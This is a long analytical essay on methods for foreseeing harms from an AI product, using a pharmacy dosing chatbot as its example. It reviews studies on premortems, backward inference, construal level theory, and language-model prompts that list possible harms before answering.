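Searching for causes differs from predicting consequences, and people may be better at it. Clarke and Blake explain why the two tasks differ in *The Inverse Forecast Effect*. A shot in the head commonly causes death, but most deaths have other causes. Likewise, a fatal dosing error would almost certainly lead the chain to withdraw its chatbot, but cost, complaints or a dispute with a supplier might be more common reasons for a withdrawal. People will therefore think of different things when asked what a dosing error would lead to than when asked what led to the withdrawal.

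Clarke and Blake tested the two directions on 128 students, using four real violent incidents in British pubs. One began with an argument over a game of pool and ended with customers attacking the manager. Half the students started from the first event and rated five candidates for what came next. The others started from the last event and rated five candidates for what came just before. After each step, the students learned the right answer and went on to the next. The researchers took care that the false candidates did not favour either direction.

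The accuracy score is four times the rating of the true event minus the sum of the ratings of the four false ones, so someone who rates all five alike scores zero. Students working backwards averaged 2.05 and students working forwards averaged −0.33. This gap was large compared with the variation among students, but neither group did well. Dividing by four shows that, on a seven-point scale, the backward group rated the true event only about half a point above the average false one, while the forward group rated them about the same.

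In a second experiment, 80 students worked through events from other people's autobiographies. The backward group was again more accurate, and the difference was clear for three of the four life stories. Clarke and Blake leave the reason open. People may have more practice at tracing how things came about, situations may have more possible futures than possible pasts, or written stories may contain more clues to what came earlier.

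The students were recognising causes on a list, but the pharmacy's staff would have to think of causes themselves. Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2024) tested something closer to this in *Temporal asymmetries in inferring unobserved past and future events*. They showed 36 people segments of a television drama and asked them to write down what had happened just before a segment or what would happen just after it. People wrote roughly the same number of events in both directions. But when looking backwards, they wrote 1.6 times as many events that matched something in the story as when looking forwards, and about a third as many that matched nothing. When 37 people did the task with a different series, they wrote four times as many matching events looking backwards, and about half as many that matched nothing.

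This is almost the reverse of the result from 1989. Mitchell and her colleagues found that people gave more reasons, but did not check the quality of those reasons. Xu and colleagues found that people made no more guesses about the past than about the future, but that their guesses about the past were more accurate. Much of that advantage came from the dialogue, so the two studies together do not show that prospective hindsight improves both number and accuracy. The characters talked about the past more than the future, with 52 references against 30 in one series and 46 against 7 in the other, and viewers picked up on what they said. A smaller advantage remained for events that nobody had mentioned. For the scene immediately before or after, which the researchers had asked about, there was no reliable difference between guessing the past and guessing the future.

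The experiments on backward inference are good evidence for the value of investigating real incidents, including a competitor's, but much weaker evidence for the value of inventing them. An investigator of a real chatbot failure can reason backwards from transcripts, complaints and a patient's account of what she read on the screen. An imagined failure has only the details its author gave it.

The order in which people think about events can still affect their predictions when they have the same information. In *Forecasting and Backcasting*, Ebert, Gilbert and Wilson (2009) asked 99 students how happy they would be a week or two after winning $1,000 towards their car expenses. Some first imagined winning, while others first imagined how they would feel at the later date and then added the win. The second group expected to be happier (7.73 against 6.85 on a nine-point scale), and more of them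 thought only about the prize (26 of 47 compared with 13 of 46). The different starting point changed what came to mind, but it focused people on one event and made their predictions more extreme. The students were predicting feelings rather than identifying causes, so the result is of limited use to a safety team.

### One failure with thirteen causes

Suppose ten pharmacy employees each list four separate harms in answer to "What could go wrong?", for a total of 40 entries, while ten others explain a failure that has already led to the chatbot's withdrawal and write 30% more, or 52 entries. If each person in the second group has one failure in mind, the 52 entries describe at most ten failures, and fewer if several people choose the same one. Four of them might well choose a fatal dose of warfarin. They could give excellent lists of causes, such as an old prescription added to a new one,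 a clinic's change that arrived late, and a patient who asked twice and followed both answers, and still add only one harm to the chain's total.

The range of harms people consider depends on how the question describes the failure. When people are asked "A patient died after a double dose. Why?", every reason they give is a cause of the same harm. The question "We had to withdraw the chatbot. Why?" lets them consider different kinds of failure, since a death, a data leak or a lawsuit could each lead to a withdrawal. But it leaves out harms that would never lead to one, such as years of slightly worse answers in Spanish.

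Finding more causes is still useful because one cause can lead to several harms. A late update from the clinic could result in a wrong dose, a missed warning about aspirin and an unneeded refill. A team that finds this cause while explaining one death can therefore prevent several other harms it never listed. This benefit would show up in a score based on changes to the product, but not in one based on the number of harms.

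The extra causes may also be ones that excuse the people listing them. *Problems with Premortems* (Gandhi, 2021) found that people who explain their own imagined failure tend to blame things outside their control, such as bad luck, more than their own skill or effort. The pharmacy's staff might list many problems with careless patients and slow clinics but never mention that the chain launched before anyone had tested the Spanish version. An outsider, or a colleague from another department, would have less reason to leave that out.

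A long list of causes won't alert people to the kinds that are missing, either. Like the people who saw the shortened fault trees for a car, hospitality managers barely reacted when researchers removed six of the twelve causes in one branch, according to MIT Sloan Management Review's *Managing Overconfidence*. Someone who has just written thirteen plausible reasons for a dosing error probably won't notice that fraud is missing.

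One remedy is to take the failures from a checklist and use prospective hindsight to explain them. The chain could give each employee a different heading from the checklist. It could ask the employee assigned fraud, "A year ago criminals copied our chatbot and collected patients' insurance numbers. How did they do it?" Ten employees would then cover ten kinds of failure, even if all of them would otherwise have picked warfarin. But the exercise would cover fraud only if someone had already put it on the checklist.

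## The premortem

An employee who works out how criminals could copy the chatbot still has to say so, perhaps in front of the manager who approved the launch. Klein designed the premortem to help with both the thinking and the saying. At the pharmacy chain it would have five steps:

1. The project manager briefs the team on the plan to launch the chatbot.
2. The leader announces that the chatbot has failed spectacularly.
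3. For the next few minutes, everyone writes down every reason they can think of, working alone and including reasons they would normally keep to themselves as impolitic.
4. Starting with the project manager, each person reads out one new reason, and the turns continue until nobody has any left.
5. After the meeting, the project manager goes through the combined list and looks for ways to strengthen the plan.

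Bettin, Steelman and colleagues, in *Identifying and Addressing Risks in the Early Design of a Sociotechnical System*, describe two premortems that adapted these steps for a service that lends tablets through rural libraries and connects people with little computer experience to human tutors. The six team members wrote for two minutes, took turns reading out their reasons, and raised a hand when a colleague named one they had also written. They then sorted the failures into types and spent another two minutes writing down solutions. In about an hour and a half, they listed 30 possible failures and 33 solutions, and 15 of the solutions were new to everyone on the team. The failures included a borrower crushing a tablet by returning it through the library's drop box, and a librarian making the device sound hard to use. There was no comparison group, so nobody knows what the same six people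 would have come up with in an ordinary discussion of the same length.

### Thinking of a problem and admitting to it

A premortem could bring out more problems for two different reasons. People may search their knowledge better when they explain a failure as if it had already happened, or they may already know about a problem and just need a chance to mention it.

Two of Klein's anecdotes show the difference. In one, a team was preparing software for military air-campaign planners. During the premortem, a member who had kept quiet throughout a long kickoff meeting pointed out that one algorithm would take hours to run on the laptops used in the field. The algorithm's developers had already built a much faster shortcut but had been reluctant to mention it. Team members therefore knew about both the problem and the solution before the exercise started. In the other anecdote, an executive suggested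 that a research project had failed because the team had no time to prepare a business case before a corporate review. Nobody had mentioned time constraints in the 90-minute kickoff meeting. This looks more like a better search for problems, although the executive may have known about the review all along.

Klein has also demonstrated the silence on purpose. McDermott (2023), in a blog post for the American research organisation MITRE, recalls a workshop at which Klein gave the audience time to read the agenda and then asked for comments on the plan. Nobody spoke. McDermott had noticed some oddities in the order of events but had explained them away. In an earlier premortem with Klein, McDermott had felt the opposite pressure, to show that one belonged in the room by saying something insightful. Criticising the plan in an ordinary meeting may make a person look disloyal, but a premortem seems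 to make people look unprepared if they have nothing to criticise.

The pharmacy chain should know which benefit it needs from a premortem. If one employee knows that nobody tested the Spanish version, the team needs permission to speak, and an anonymous suggestion box might work as well as a premortem. But permission won't help the team foresee fraud if nobody has thought of it.

The distinction also limits what the experiments can test. Students who judge an invented plan have no boss present and lose nothing by criticising it, so they probably don't need a premortem to give them the courage to speak. Most of the evidence for that benefit therefore consists of anecdotes like Klein's.

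Some of the gain could also come from writing before talking. A 1991 meta-analysis by Mullen, Johnson and Salas, which Keysor and colleagues cite, found that groups brainstorming together produce fewer different ideas than the same number of people brainstorming alone. One likely reason is that only one person can talk at a time. Klein's third step avoids this problem, as would any exercise that starts with a few minutes of writing, even one that doesn't mention failure.

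Keysor and colleagues had 43 students do a premortem on the university's password plan, some alone and some in groups. They expected the groups to lose more confidence in the plan, but found no significant difference, and concluded that working in a group seemed to do no damage. The evidence for this is weak, because an experiment with 43 people would detect only a large difference, and because the ratings measured confidence, while the known problem with brainstorming in groups is that it produces fewer ideas.

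Some health researchers give writing a larger role in *brainwriting premortems*, where participants exchange written ideas instead of relying on discussion. *Multi-method approaches to develop and refine a tobacco cessation workflow* describes one in which participants imagined that a new procedure for helping patients stop smoking had failed at their own clinic. The variant suits people who find it hard to interrupt a senior doctor, and it would be a useful comparison condition in an experiment on premortems.

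### Confidence in an epidemic plan

Most controlled tests of the premortem have measured how confident people feel about a plan. In *Evaluating the effectiveness of the PreMortem technique on plan confidence*, Veinott, Klein and Wiggins (2010) had 178 university students assess a plan for a lockdown during an H1N1 flu epidemic under five conditions, including listing pros and cons and listing only cons. According to Collins, imagining that the plan had already failed lowered confidence about twice as much as either kind of list. When the students then proposed solutions, confidence rose most in the premortem group. Keysor and colleagues compared imagined failure with imagined success and found a large effect on confidence in the same direction (0.81 standard deviations).

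These results don't prove that the premortem reveals more problems, because confidence can fall without anyone finding a new one. Suppose two pharmacy teams write down the same four reasons why the chatbot might fail. The team whose leader has just announced a spectacular failure may still be less confident in the chatbot.

Lower confidence isn't necessarily more accurate, either. Suppose a team is 80% sure that its chatbot will last a year, and 60% sure after the premortem. The exercise has improved the team's estimate if 60 in 100 such launches last a year, but worsened it if 85 in 100 do. The students were judging a plan that nobody was going to carry out, so there was no outcome to check their confidence against. McKinsey Quarterly nevertheless reports that research shows premortems reduce *overconfidence* more than other methods do, which can't be shown without knowing how confident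 people should have been.

The students' recovery in confidence after proposing solutions is just as hard to interpret. The group that lost the most confidence also had the most to regain. Its solutions may have been better than the other groups', or the students may have felt relieved to have some.

Confidence still matters because a team that is too sure of its chatbot will stop testing early. Doubt could lead the team to test more and find more harms. An experimenter can check this by observing what teams do after a premortem.

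### Cadets and worst cases

*Premortem light* (2016) reports a field trial in which people carried out their plans. In the trial, 48 army cadets at Michigan Tech worked in small teams on six unfamiliar field challenges. Each team used a shortened premortem for half of the challenges and its usual way of checking a plan for the other half. With the premortem, the teams made better plans, got stuck on one approach less often and made fewer errors, and they took no longer overall. A later account, apparently of the same trial, gives the number of cadets as 52 and also reports fewer fouls, with no change in planning or execution time.

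This is better evidence than a confidence rating, because the cadets tested their own plans and then faced the consequences. But the usual way of checking a plan before a field challenge may involve very little thought. A short premortem could have worked simply by making the cadets stop and look for problems, as a plain request to focus on security helped the code reviewers.

Two laboratory experiments from the same university dealt with this by having every participant use either a premortem or a worst-case method. In the first, 72 people evaluated their own group's plan for an engineering task, and the two methods produced about the same number of reasons and solutions. In the second, 82 people evaluated a complex, unfamiliar plan, and those doing a premortem gave more reasons. Groups also produced more solutions than individuals did.

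In both experiments, the reasons people gave fell into different categories depending on the method, even when the totals were the same. This is the most useful result for finding harms. If a premortem and a worst-case exercise each give the pharmacy chain ten harms, and six of them are the same, the chain gets fourteen harms by running both. It would miss this if it asked only which method is better. But the categories could also differ because one method leads people to trivial reasons, and a count can't rule that out.

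### A torpedo with a known history

*How to catch a black swan* (Gallop, Willy and Bischoff, 2016) is the study closest to the pharmacy chain's question, and it used a plan whose real outcome the researchers knew. They randomly assigned 101 experienced programme managers and engineers to teams of four to six and trained each team in either brainstorming or the premortem. Every team then had 45 minutes to list risks in the same plan and recommend changes. The plan was to add a proximity fuse, which sets off the charge near a target, to a torpedo that had previously exploded only on contact.

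A panel of senior faculty members then judged the results without knowing which technique each team had used. They scored each risk for creativity and plausibility, and each recommended change for creativity and usefulness. An item counted as "quality" only if it scored above 70 on both measures. The panel also checked which teams had named the original project's "black swans," hard-to-predict and potentially catastrophic problems that the real planners had missed.

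Collins reports that the premortem teams did significantly better on all three outcomes. They listed more quality risks, recommended more effective changes and were more successful at identifying the black swans. In a dissertation with the same title, Gallop credits the technique with making it safe for team members to criticise each other and question assumptions. Observers in the sessions recorded how often people offered new risks, built on a colleague's idea, criticised one or gave a different perspective.

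This study covers more of the measures that matter for deployment harms than any other controlled premortem study. The panel's scores are expert ratings of quality, the black swans are a small test of coverage, and the recommended changes give some evidence of downstream utility. The participants were also professionals with relevant experience.

The result is still less certain than it would be with 101 independent participants, because they worked in only 17 to 25 teams, or roughly ten for each technique. All the teams also assessed the same torpedo project. If that project could easily have gone wrong in five other ways, a team that foresaw those five would have got no credit for them as black swans.

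The rule for quality risks may also have favoured the premortem. An obvious risk, such as a failed record lookup at the pharmacy, would score high on plausibility but low on creativity, so it would not count. That rule makes sense for a study of surprising risks, but a pharmacy chain has to list the obvious ones too, and a method that is good at finding surprises could be no better than a form at finding those.

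The comparison with brainstorming has a flaw that is harder to fix after the fact. If the premortem teams followed Klein's steps, they wrote alone before they spoke, while the brainstorming teams presumably talked from the start. Groups lose ideas when they brainstorm aloud, so the silent writing alone could explain the premortem's advantage. A third set of teams, writing silently in answer to "What could go wrong?", would have shown whether it did.

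Field experience is broader but less controlled. EFCOG, a group of US Department of Energy contractors, reviewed 39 premortems that project teams carried out over almost eight years at the Savannah River Site, a nuclear facility in South Carolina. The reviewers firmly endorsed the technique. They had chosen to study it because people at the site already believed it had greatly improved how they identified risks, so the reviewers were unlikely to have started out as sceptics.

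### Blaming somebody else

The best evidence against relying on the premortem comes from Linnea Gandhi, Annie Duke and Maurice Schweitzer, who ran a pilot and three preregistered studies with a total of 2,345 people. In the largest study, 937 people predicted the results of the NBA playoffs. Another 708 made fantasy-football predictions, 615 set a health goal, and 85 solved anagrams in the pilot.

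Some participants did a premortem on their own prediction or goal. Depending on the study, others imagined a good outcome (a "preparade"), imagined an outcome without any hint of whether it was good or bad (a "preflection"), or did nothing. Those who imagined an outcome listed at least two reasons for it. Everyone could then try to improve their results, for example by doing research or changing their prediction.

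The premortem lowered confidence, especially compared with the preparade. It also raised the share of reasons outside the person's control. But the groups did not differ in whether they took action to improve their results. The study appeared in *Academy of Management Proceedings* in 2022 and does not seem to have been published as a full journal article.

The blame-shifting may be partly reasonable, because a fan who predicts the winner of a basketball series doesn't control the players. The researchers call it bias mainly because people explain an imagined success differently. Someone who credits skill for a win and blames bad luck for a loss is judging the same contest by two standards. The comparison alone can't show which explanation is closer to the truth, and people may be explaining the success badly rather than the failure.

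The lack of action is more worrying for anyone hoping that doubt leads to more testing. It seems to conflict with the cadets' fewer errors and the torpedo teams' better recommendations. The most likely explanation is that Gallop and colleagues asked for changes and the cadets had to carry out their plans straight away, while Gandhi's participants could skip the extra research with little consequence. Klein's procedure leaves the changes to the project manager after the meeting, when they are also easy to skip. Bettin's team wrote solutions before anyone left the room, which seems a sensible precaution.

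### A team judging its own AI product

The pharmacy chain's product team has more reason to blame outside causes than someone predicting basketball scores does. Careless patients and slow clinics can cause failures, but the team may stop looking for other causes once it has named them.

Teams can make good changes even in response to failures with external causes. Several failures in the tablet-lending project were largely beyond the team's control, such as an outage of the video service. The team had the system detect the outage and tell the user that the problem was temporary and not their fault. The chain could do something similar by asking everyone who names an outside cause, "Which decision of ours let this reach a patient?" Nobody has tested whether the extra question works, but it takes almost no time to ask.

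A premortem on AI harms would also have to change what counts as failure. In Klein's version, the leader announces that the project has failed, but a chatbot can succeed commercially and still harm people. *Foresight for ethical AI* (Dorton, Ministero and colleagues, 2023) recommends premortems for foreseeing ethical harms from AI, but leaves open whether the method can target those harms rather than general project risks.

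Dorton and colleagues' main example is predictive policing, the use of data to predict where crimes will happen or who will commit them. They list four factors behind its harms: police officers lacked training in recording data, some deliberately kept crime figures low, nobody told them what to do with the predictions, and biased records produced biased predictions that seemed objective and became self-confirming. They match three of these factors to risks people had identified in premortems.

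However, those premortems concerned other systems. For instance, one match for the missing police guidance is the library project, where the team had imagined librarians failing to follow the protocol. Dorton and colleagues already knew what had gone wrong in policing, so they could look for similar items on old lists, and fairly general items will match many failures. The only factor without a match is the self-confirming bias, for which they suggest wargames instead. This is arguably the most important of the four factors, because it explains how the system could keep sending police to the same neighbourhoods.

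A company may also have reasons not to write down the results of a premortem. Miller and Rosenblum (2017), who used premortems on government strategy, warn that results can leak to the press or Congress, and that participants may use the exercise to water down or delay a plan. They therefore ran theirs quietly, in a trusted group and without a written record. For AI developers, Dorton and colleagues explain, liability often depends on whether they could reasonably have foreseen a harm. A signed list of foreseen harms could therefore be used against the company in court.

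Without a record, though, nobody can later compare the list with what happened, and an employee who raised a problem can't show that the company ignored it. A premortem held in secret might still give doubters permission to speak, but it would do little for anyone outside the room, including the patients.

For high-hazard uses, Bettin and colleagues recommend the method alongside more deliberate ones, and they suggest that participants could consult a risk taxonomy as well as their own ideas. Dosing advice at a pharmacy is a high-hazard use, so the chain would still need its HAZOP table and its list of harm types.

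### Premortem prompts for language models

Researchers can use language models to study the search benefit separately, because a model working alone faces no pressure from colleagues to stay quiet. Several groups have written prompts based on the premortem since 2025, and their results depend heavily on the task.

The prompt made little difference to forecasting. *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues, 2025) compared 37 prompts with a plain request on 100 questions about events in December 2024, using four models from that year. The premortem prompt had the model imagine that the event had definitely happened and explain why, then do the same for the event not happening. This is more balanced than Klein's version, which covers only failure.

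The researchers measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't). Lower is better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. The models averaged between 0.208 and 0.227. The premortem prompt improved the score by 0.008, which was not statistically significant in the main analysis (adjusted p = 0.77). A simpler analysis put the gain at 0.013, which was also not significant after the researchers corrected for the number of prompts. Combining the premortem with a prompt about hypothetical scenarios made the score 0.004 worse, but this difference was not significant either. The few prompts that helped in the simpler analysis included two that told the model to start from how often similar events happen.

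This fits the human evidence fairly well. Explaining an outcome may help people think of more reasons, but a forecaster still has to judge how much weight each one deserves.

Prompts of this kind did much better at preventing harmful answers. *InvThink* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2025) had models list possible harms, work out their consequences and then answer in a way that avoided them. It tested the method on 2,652 harmful requests involving medicine, law and finance, and three other language models rated the answers from 1 (least harmful) to 5. The table gives the average ratings for three small models when only the prompt changed.

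| Instruction | Gemma 7B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Qwen 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.15 | 3.38 | 3.12 |
| Reason step by step | 3.23 | 3.50 | 2.91 |
| Plain safety instruction | 2.82 | 2.64 | 2.39 |
| List the harms first | 2.38 | 2.17 | 2.02 |

Listing harms beat the plain safety instruction by 15 to 18%. Ordinary step-by-step reasoning helped only one of the three models, so more reasoning alone doesn't explain the gain. The prompt to list harms also did about as well as ordinary safety training on some 30,000 examples. After that training, the same models scored 2.49, 2.11 and 1.95. Training the models on examples that began by listing harms lowered the ratings further.

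But the method is a premortem mostly in name. Kim and colleagues have the model list harms that might occur, without telling it that the answer has already hurt someone. Among the pharmacy's four questions, this is closer to "What could go wrong?" than to the one about the year-old failure. They also compared training examples whose reasoning ran forwards with examples whose reasoning started from harms. The balance between safety and helpfulness depended on a later stage of reinforcement learning, not on the direction of reasoning.

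Planning tasks are a little closer to harm-finding, because some mistakes in a plan stay hidden until a later step. *SIMMER* (2026), a benchmark for such delayed failures, tested GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model, on 100 tasks with and without a prompt for "counterfactual foresight". The prompt made the model run through a set of checks on what could fail before it wrote the plan. With the prompt, plans had an average of 1.48 fewer failures, 0.90 of them immediate and 0.58 delayed. Irreversible failures fell by 0.18 from an average of 0.55, or about a third, though the margin of error on that drop runs from almost nothing to 0.35. Since the checks are partly a checklist, the result can't show whether foresight or the checklist caused the improvement.

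*PreFlect* (2026), a prompt for reviewing an AI agent's plan before it acts, openly combines the two. It gives the reviewing model a list of error types and examples of earlier successes and failures, and limits it to the two most critical errors. That limit probably reduces false alarms, but it would be wrong for the pharmacy chain, which wants to find as many real harms as possible before ranking them.

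A model's advance list may also be a poor guide to what will matter later. In *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?*, Reber, Reber and colleagues (2026) asked models to predict the cruxes of a forecast, meaning the factual questions that repeated forecasts would disagree on and that could change the answer. They used 11 prompts, one of them a premortem, for 15 events on the forecasting site Metaculus. Another model had already forecast each event 29 or 30 times. The researchers collected the actual disagreements from these forecasts, which the predicting model had not seen, and grouped similar cruxes.

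Only 39.9% of the groups contained both a predicted and an actual crux, compared with the 70.9% expected if the labels "predicted" and "actual" were shuffled at random. So the predictions were mostly about different questions from those the forecasts depended on. The forecasts drew on web searches that the predicting model had not seen, which explains some of the gap. But a similar gap appeared for 59 basketball games in which the model had all the same reports in advance (13.4% against 39.2%).

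The result pools all the prompts, so the premortem might have done better or worse than the others. A crux in a forecast is also not the same thing as a harm. Still, the pharmacy chain would be unwise to treat a language model's premortem on its chatbot as a substitute for testing the chatbot in a few thousand conversations.

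## Psychological distance and concrete detail

A premortem can produce a useful explanation that leaves out the people involved. "The dosing data were out of date" could explain why the pharmacy's chatbot failed, but it doesn't mention the patient, the pill box or the time of day. Scenario exercises supply those details, and construal level theory is the best-known psychological reason to expect this to help.

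According to construal level theory, which the psychologists Yaacov Trope and Nira Liberman set out at length in 2010, people picture distant events in general terms and near ones in detail. Psychological distance is how far an event feels from oneself in time, place, social connection or likelihood. *Effects of Psychological Distance on Mental Abstraction* (Calderon, Mac Giolla and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a friend's wedding. A year ahead, a guest thinks of well-dressed people celebrating a couple's love, but the day before, the guest thinks about what to wear and how to get from the hotel to the ceremony.

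People might sensibly think about remote events in general terms because general ideas are more likely to hold when the circumstances are unknown. *The Effects of Psychological Distance on Abstraction* (Soderberg, Callahan and colleagues, 2015) gives the example that asking someone to "play a CD" works only where CDs exist, while "play some music" makes sense in almost any time or place.

The theory leads to an argument for scenario exercises with three premises:

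1. AI harms feel distant to the people who assess them.
2. Distance hides specific harms, because people think about distant events in general terms.
3. A concrete scenario removes the distance and so reveals the harms.

The argument depends on all three. For example, if the pharmacy team already feels close to its patients, there is no distance for a story about Denise to remove.

### How distant a pharmacy feels

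Some AI harms probably feel remote. *The Probabilistic Price of Life Across Time* (Law et al., 2024) names unaligned AI as an example of a threat to distant generations. In its first study, 246 Americans made 44 choices between saving one person today for certain and saving ten people in the future with a probability between 0 and 100%. The ten people would live between 100 and 100,000 years from now. The further in the future they were, the higher the probability participants required before choosing to save them.

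That study measured how much people value future lives, though, and a chatbot that launches next month is very different from a catastrophe in the year 3000. For the pharmacy chain, some of the four kinds of distance are small and others may be large. The launch is weeks away and the branches belong to the company, so any harm is close in time and place. But a healthy 30-year-old product manager may feel far from Denise, who is 74, and almost everyone on the team will consider a fatal overdose unlikely. A pharmacist who sees patients like Denise every day may not feel distant from her at all.

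Researchers don't appear to have measured how distant AI harms feel to the people who assess them at work. The premise that they feel distant is plausible for some teams and some harms, but it is an assumption.

### Fewer drawbacks next year

In *The Pros and Cons of Temporally Near and Distant Action*, Eyal and colleagues (2004) tested something close to the claim that distance hides harms. They first showed that people consider the arguments against an action only if there are enough arguments in its favour, but consider the arguments in favour regardless of those against. For example, someone who sees no point in a pharmacy chatbot won't worry about its privacy settings. Eyal and colleagues therefore classed drawbacks as secondary details and predicted that people would neglect them when an action is far off.

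In five further studies, participants thought of more advantages and fewer drawbacks when an action was further in the future. The actions were new exam procedures, public policies, and personal and interpersonal behaviour. If the same is true of the pharmacy chain, its team will list fewer harms a year before the launch, when changes are easier to make, than in the last week.

This is the most relevant evidence for the premise, because the participants produced their own lists, as a team looking for harms would. But the lists for next year may have been shorter partly because those events really had fewer drawbacks. Changing an exam procedure tomorrow hurts students who have already prepared for the old one, and a favour promised for tomorrow may clash with other plans, but neither problem applies to next year's versions. The number of drawbacks listed also doesn't show whether the missing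 ones were specific or serious, or whether they would have happened.

The studies also varied only time, so they can't show that people overlook harms to strangers or harms they consider unlikely. Many results in the same literature have failed when other researchers repeated the experiments.

### From half a standard deviation to almost nothing

Soderberg and colleagues combined 267 experiments from 106 papers to test whether distance makes people think more abstractly and whether it affects later judgements and behaviour. They found a medium-sized effect in both cases. The average effect on abstract thinking was 0.47 standard deviations in laboratories connected with the theory's founders and 0.48 in independent laboratories. An effect of 0.48 means that someone thinking about a distant event will give a more abstract answer than someone thinking about a near one about 63% of the time,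 compared with 50% by chance.

These averages are too high if researchers left their failed experiments unpublished. Small experiments produce widely scattered results, so a complete literature should contain about as many with unusually weak effects as with unusually strong ones. Soderberg and colleagues found too few weak ones. A standard correction added 39 "missing" studies and lowered the estimate to 0.30 (95% interval 0.23 to 0.37).

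They warned that the correction could be too harsh, because the gap might reflect real differences between experiments. They also noted that unreliable measures make effects look smaller, and chose to let this error offset any publication bias. They acknowledged that the two errors might not be the same size.

According to Calderon and colleagues, a 2024 reanalysis of the same data by Maier and others, using a newer Bayesian correction, put the effect of distance on abstraction near zero. It also found far more positive results than experiments of this size should produce. The median experiment in this literature had about 70 participants, which gives it roughly a one in four chance of detecting an effect of 0.30, so most experiments should have failed even if the effect were that large.

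The bluntest critique, Replication Index's blog post *Construal Level Theory is Bullshit* (2022), found no credible evidence for the effects and predicted that a planned replication would reach the same result. But the same blog's *Closer to Zero Does Not Mean Closer to the Truth* argues that the Bayesian correction can pull estimates of real effects towards zero. Depending on the correction, the old data support anything from a modest effect to none.

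Calderon and colleagues carried out the planned replication, in which 78 laboratories tested 11,775 people in 27 countries and regions. Participants saw everyday actions, such as locking a door, and chose between a concrete description ("putting a key in the lock") and an abstract one ("securing the house"). Each person imagined the actions in either the near or the far version of one kind of distance. The table gives the difference between the two versions in standard deviations. A positive number means people chose more abstract descriptions in the far version, as the theory predicts.

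| Distance | Near and far versions | Original study | Replication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Tomorrow, or next year | 0.92 | 0.08 |
| Place | A new apartment near one's own city, or near a distant one | 0.55 | 0.04 |
| Social connection | A person much like oneself, or a very different one | none | −0.27 |
| Likelihood | Helping a friend who has a 95% chance of moving, or a 5% chance | none | 0.03 |

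Only the result for time was both in the predicted direction and distinguishable from zero, though barely. People who imagined next year chose an average of 0.32 more abstract descriptions out of 19. The original experiment had 32 participants, but a new one would need 4,927 for an 80% chance of detecting an effect as small as 0.08.

The reversed result for social connection came from a flaw in the questionnaire. The abstract descriptions tend to sound more flattering, and people chose flattering descriptions for someone like themselves. When Calderon and colleagues allowed for this, the effect fell to 0.006.

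In the replication, people rated the far versions as 0.98 to 1.98 standard deviations more distant than the near ones. In earlier testing, telling people directly to think abstractly had shifted their questionnaire answers by 1.42 standard deviations. So people felt the distance and the questionnaire could detect abstract thinking, yet the distance hardly changed how abstractly they thought. If that is generally true, making a harm feel closer won't by itself bring its details to mind.

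Defenders of the theory responded in *The Effect of Psychological Distance on Level of Construal*. They objected that many participants were inattentive or were not native speakers of the language used, that some translations changed the meaning, that the manipulations of distance were weak or confusing, and that the checks did not test the manipulations actually used. Their reanalysis of some of the data and a new study both showed an effect of distance in time.

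The replication data count against some of these objections. About 17% of participants failed a comprehension question, but the effect of time was still 0.08 without them. Bad translations should have produced different results in different languages, but Calderon and colleagues found no sign of that. The objection to the checks is harder to dismiss, because participants rated a distance used in one of the experiments they had not taken part in.

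A second large test also gave the theory little support. *Empirical Audit of Construal Level Theory* (2025) repeated 20 randomly chosen published studies with 6,513 people in total, using samples 2.5 times the original size. Nineteen failed to replicate.

Some newer work does support the theory, much of it from teams that include Trope and Liberman. In *Construing hypotheticals*, Grinfeld, Wakslak and colleagues ran six preregistered studies with 1,605 people, using the same questionnaire as the replication, and found that people describe actions more abstractly when the actions are more hypothetical.

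Other studies measured how much detail people imagine, which matters more for finding harms. *Level of Detail in Near and Far Future Imagined Events*, an earlier conference report by Levit, Grinfeld and colleagues, found that people imagined probable meetings in more detail than improbable ones, a difference of 0.47 standard deviations. The differences for place and social connection were 0.20 and 0.31. *Level of Detail in Mental Images of Near and Far Episodes*, by Levit-Mor, Grinfeld and colleagues, reports six studies with 1,660 people. Distance affected how detailed people judged their images to be, and imagining an episode in more or less detail affected how far away it felt.

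These participants judged their own images, so they may have reported what they expect near events to look like. *Thinking in 3D* avoids that problem by analysing written narratives. It found that accounts of more distant events were more abstract and contained less specific detail.

The claim that any kind of distance makes people think more abstractly is not a sound basis for designing risk assessments. The narrower claim that people picture distant events in less detail has some support. But a detailed scenario can still leave out harms, as when a writer describes Denise's kitchen down to the calendar on the fridge but nothing goes wrong there.

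General thinking can also help, because an entry such as "the record may be out of date" covers more harms than a detailed account of one late update. According to the theory, abstract ideas carry over to unknown circumstances, which is useful when listing harms that haven't happened yet.

### Co-writing one's own bad day

The best evidence on whether a story can make a risk feel closer comes from Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *The As-If Machine*. They built a system that helps people write about their own lives in an imagined future. It works in several steps:

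1. The participant fills in a form about their circumstances.
2. A language model writes an opening in which the event begins to affect this person.
3. The model forecasts the consequences and combines them with the opening into a plot, which the participant doesn't see.
4. The participant continues the opening, and whenever they pause, the model suggests a few more words, which they can accept or ignore.

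The first experiment, with 1,007 American adults, was about science funding. Participants spent about six minutes writing about having to wait 14 months to see a specialist because of cuts to grants that train specialists. The second, with 894 people, was about a cyberattack on satellites that disrupts daily life.

In both experiments, one comparison group read an expert-written story on the same topic, and another used the same writing system to write about an unrelated topic, either meeting a celebrity or sounds turning into colours. The table shows how much higher the co-writers scored than each comparison group, in standard deviations.

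| Topic and measure | Against the expert's story | Against unrelated writing |
|---|---|---|
| Science funding: closeness | 0.36 | 0.80 |
| Science funding: policy attitudes | 0.16 | 0.10 |
| Satellite security: closeness | 0.38 | 0.90 |
| Satellite security: policy attitudes | 0.54 | 0.67 |

All of these differences except the 0.10 were statistically significant. On a nine-point scale, people who had written about the satellite attack rated its effects on their daily lives at 7.94, compared with 6.96 for those who had read the expert's story and 6.03 for those who had written about something unrelated. Even the lowest rating is above the middle of the scale, so the risk did not feel especially remote to people who had just been writing about something else, although Ashkinaze and colleagues suggest that people may not realise how much they depend on satellites until the satellites fail.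 This is a reason to check that a risk feels distant before trying to make it feel closer.

The closeness result is consistent, but the task itself almost guarantees part of it. One question was whether participants could clearly imagine how science cuts could affect them personally, and the co-writers had just spent six minutes imagining that. The expert's story in that experiment was about a girl whose cancer was cured by an immunotherapy, so its readers had seen nothing about cuts. The satellite comparison is fairer because its expert story, from a NATO workshop, described the everyday consequences of an attack. Co-writing still had about the same advantage there.

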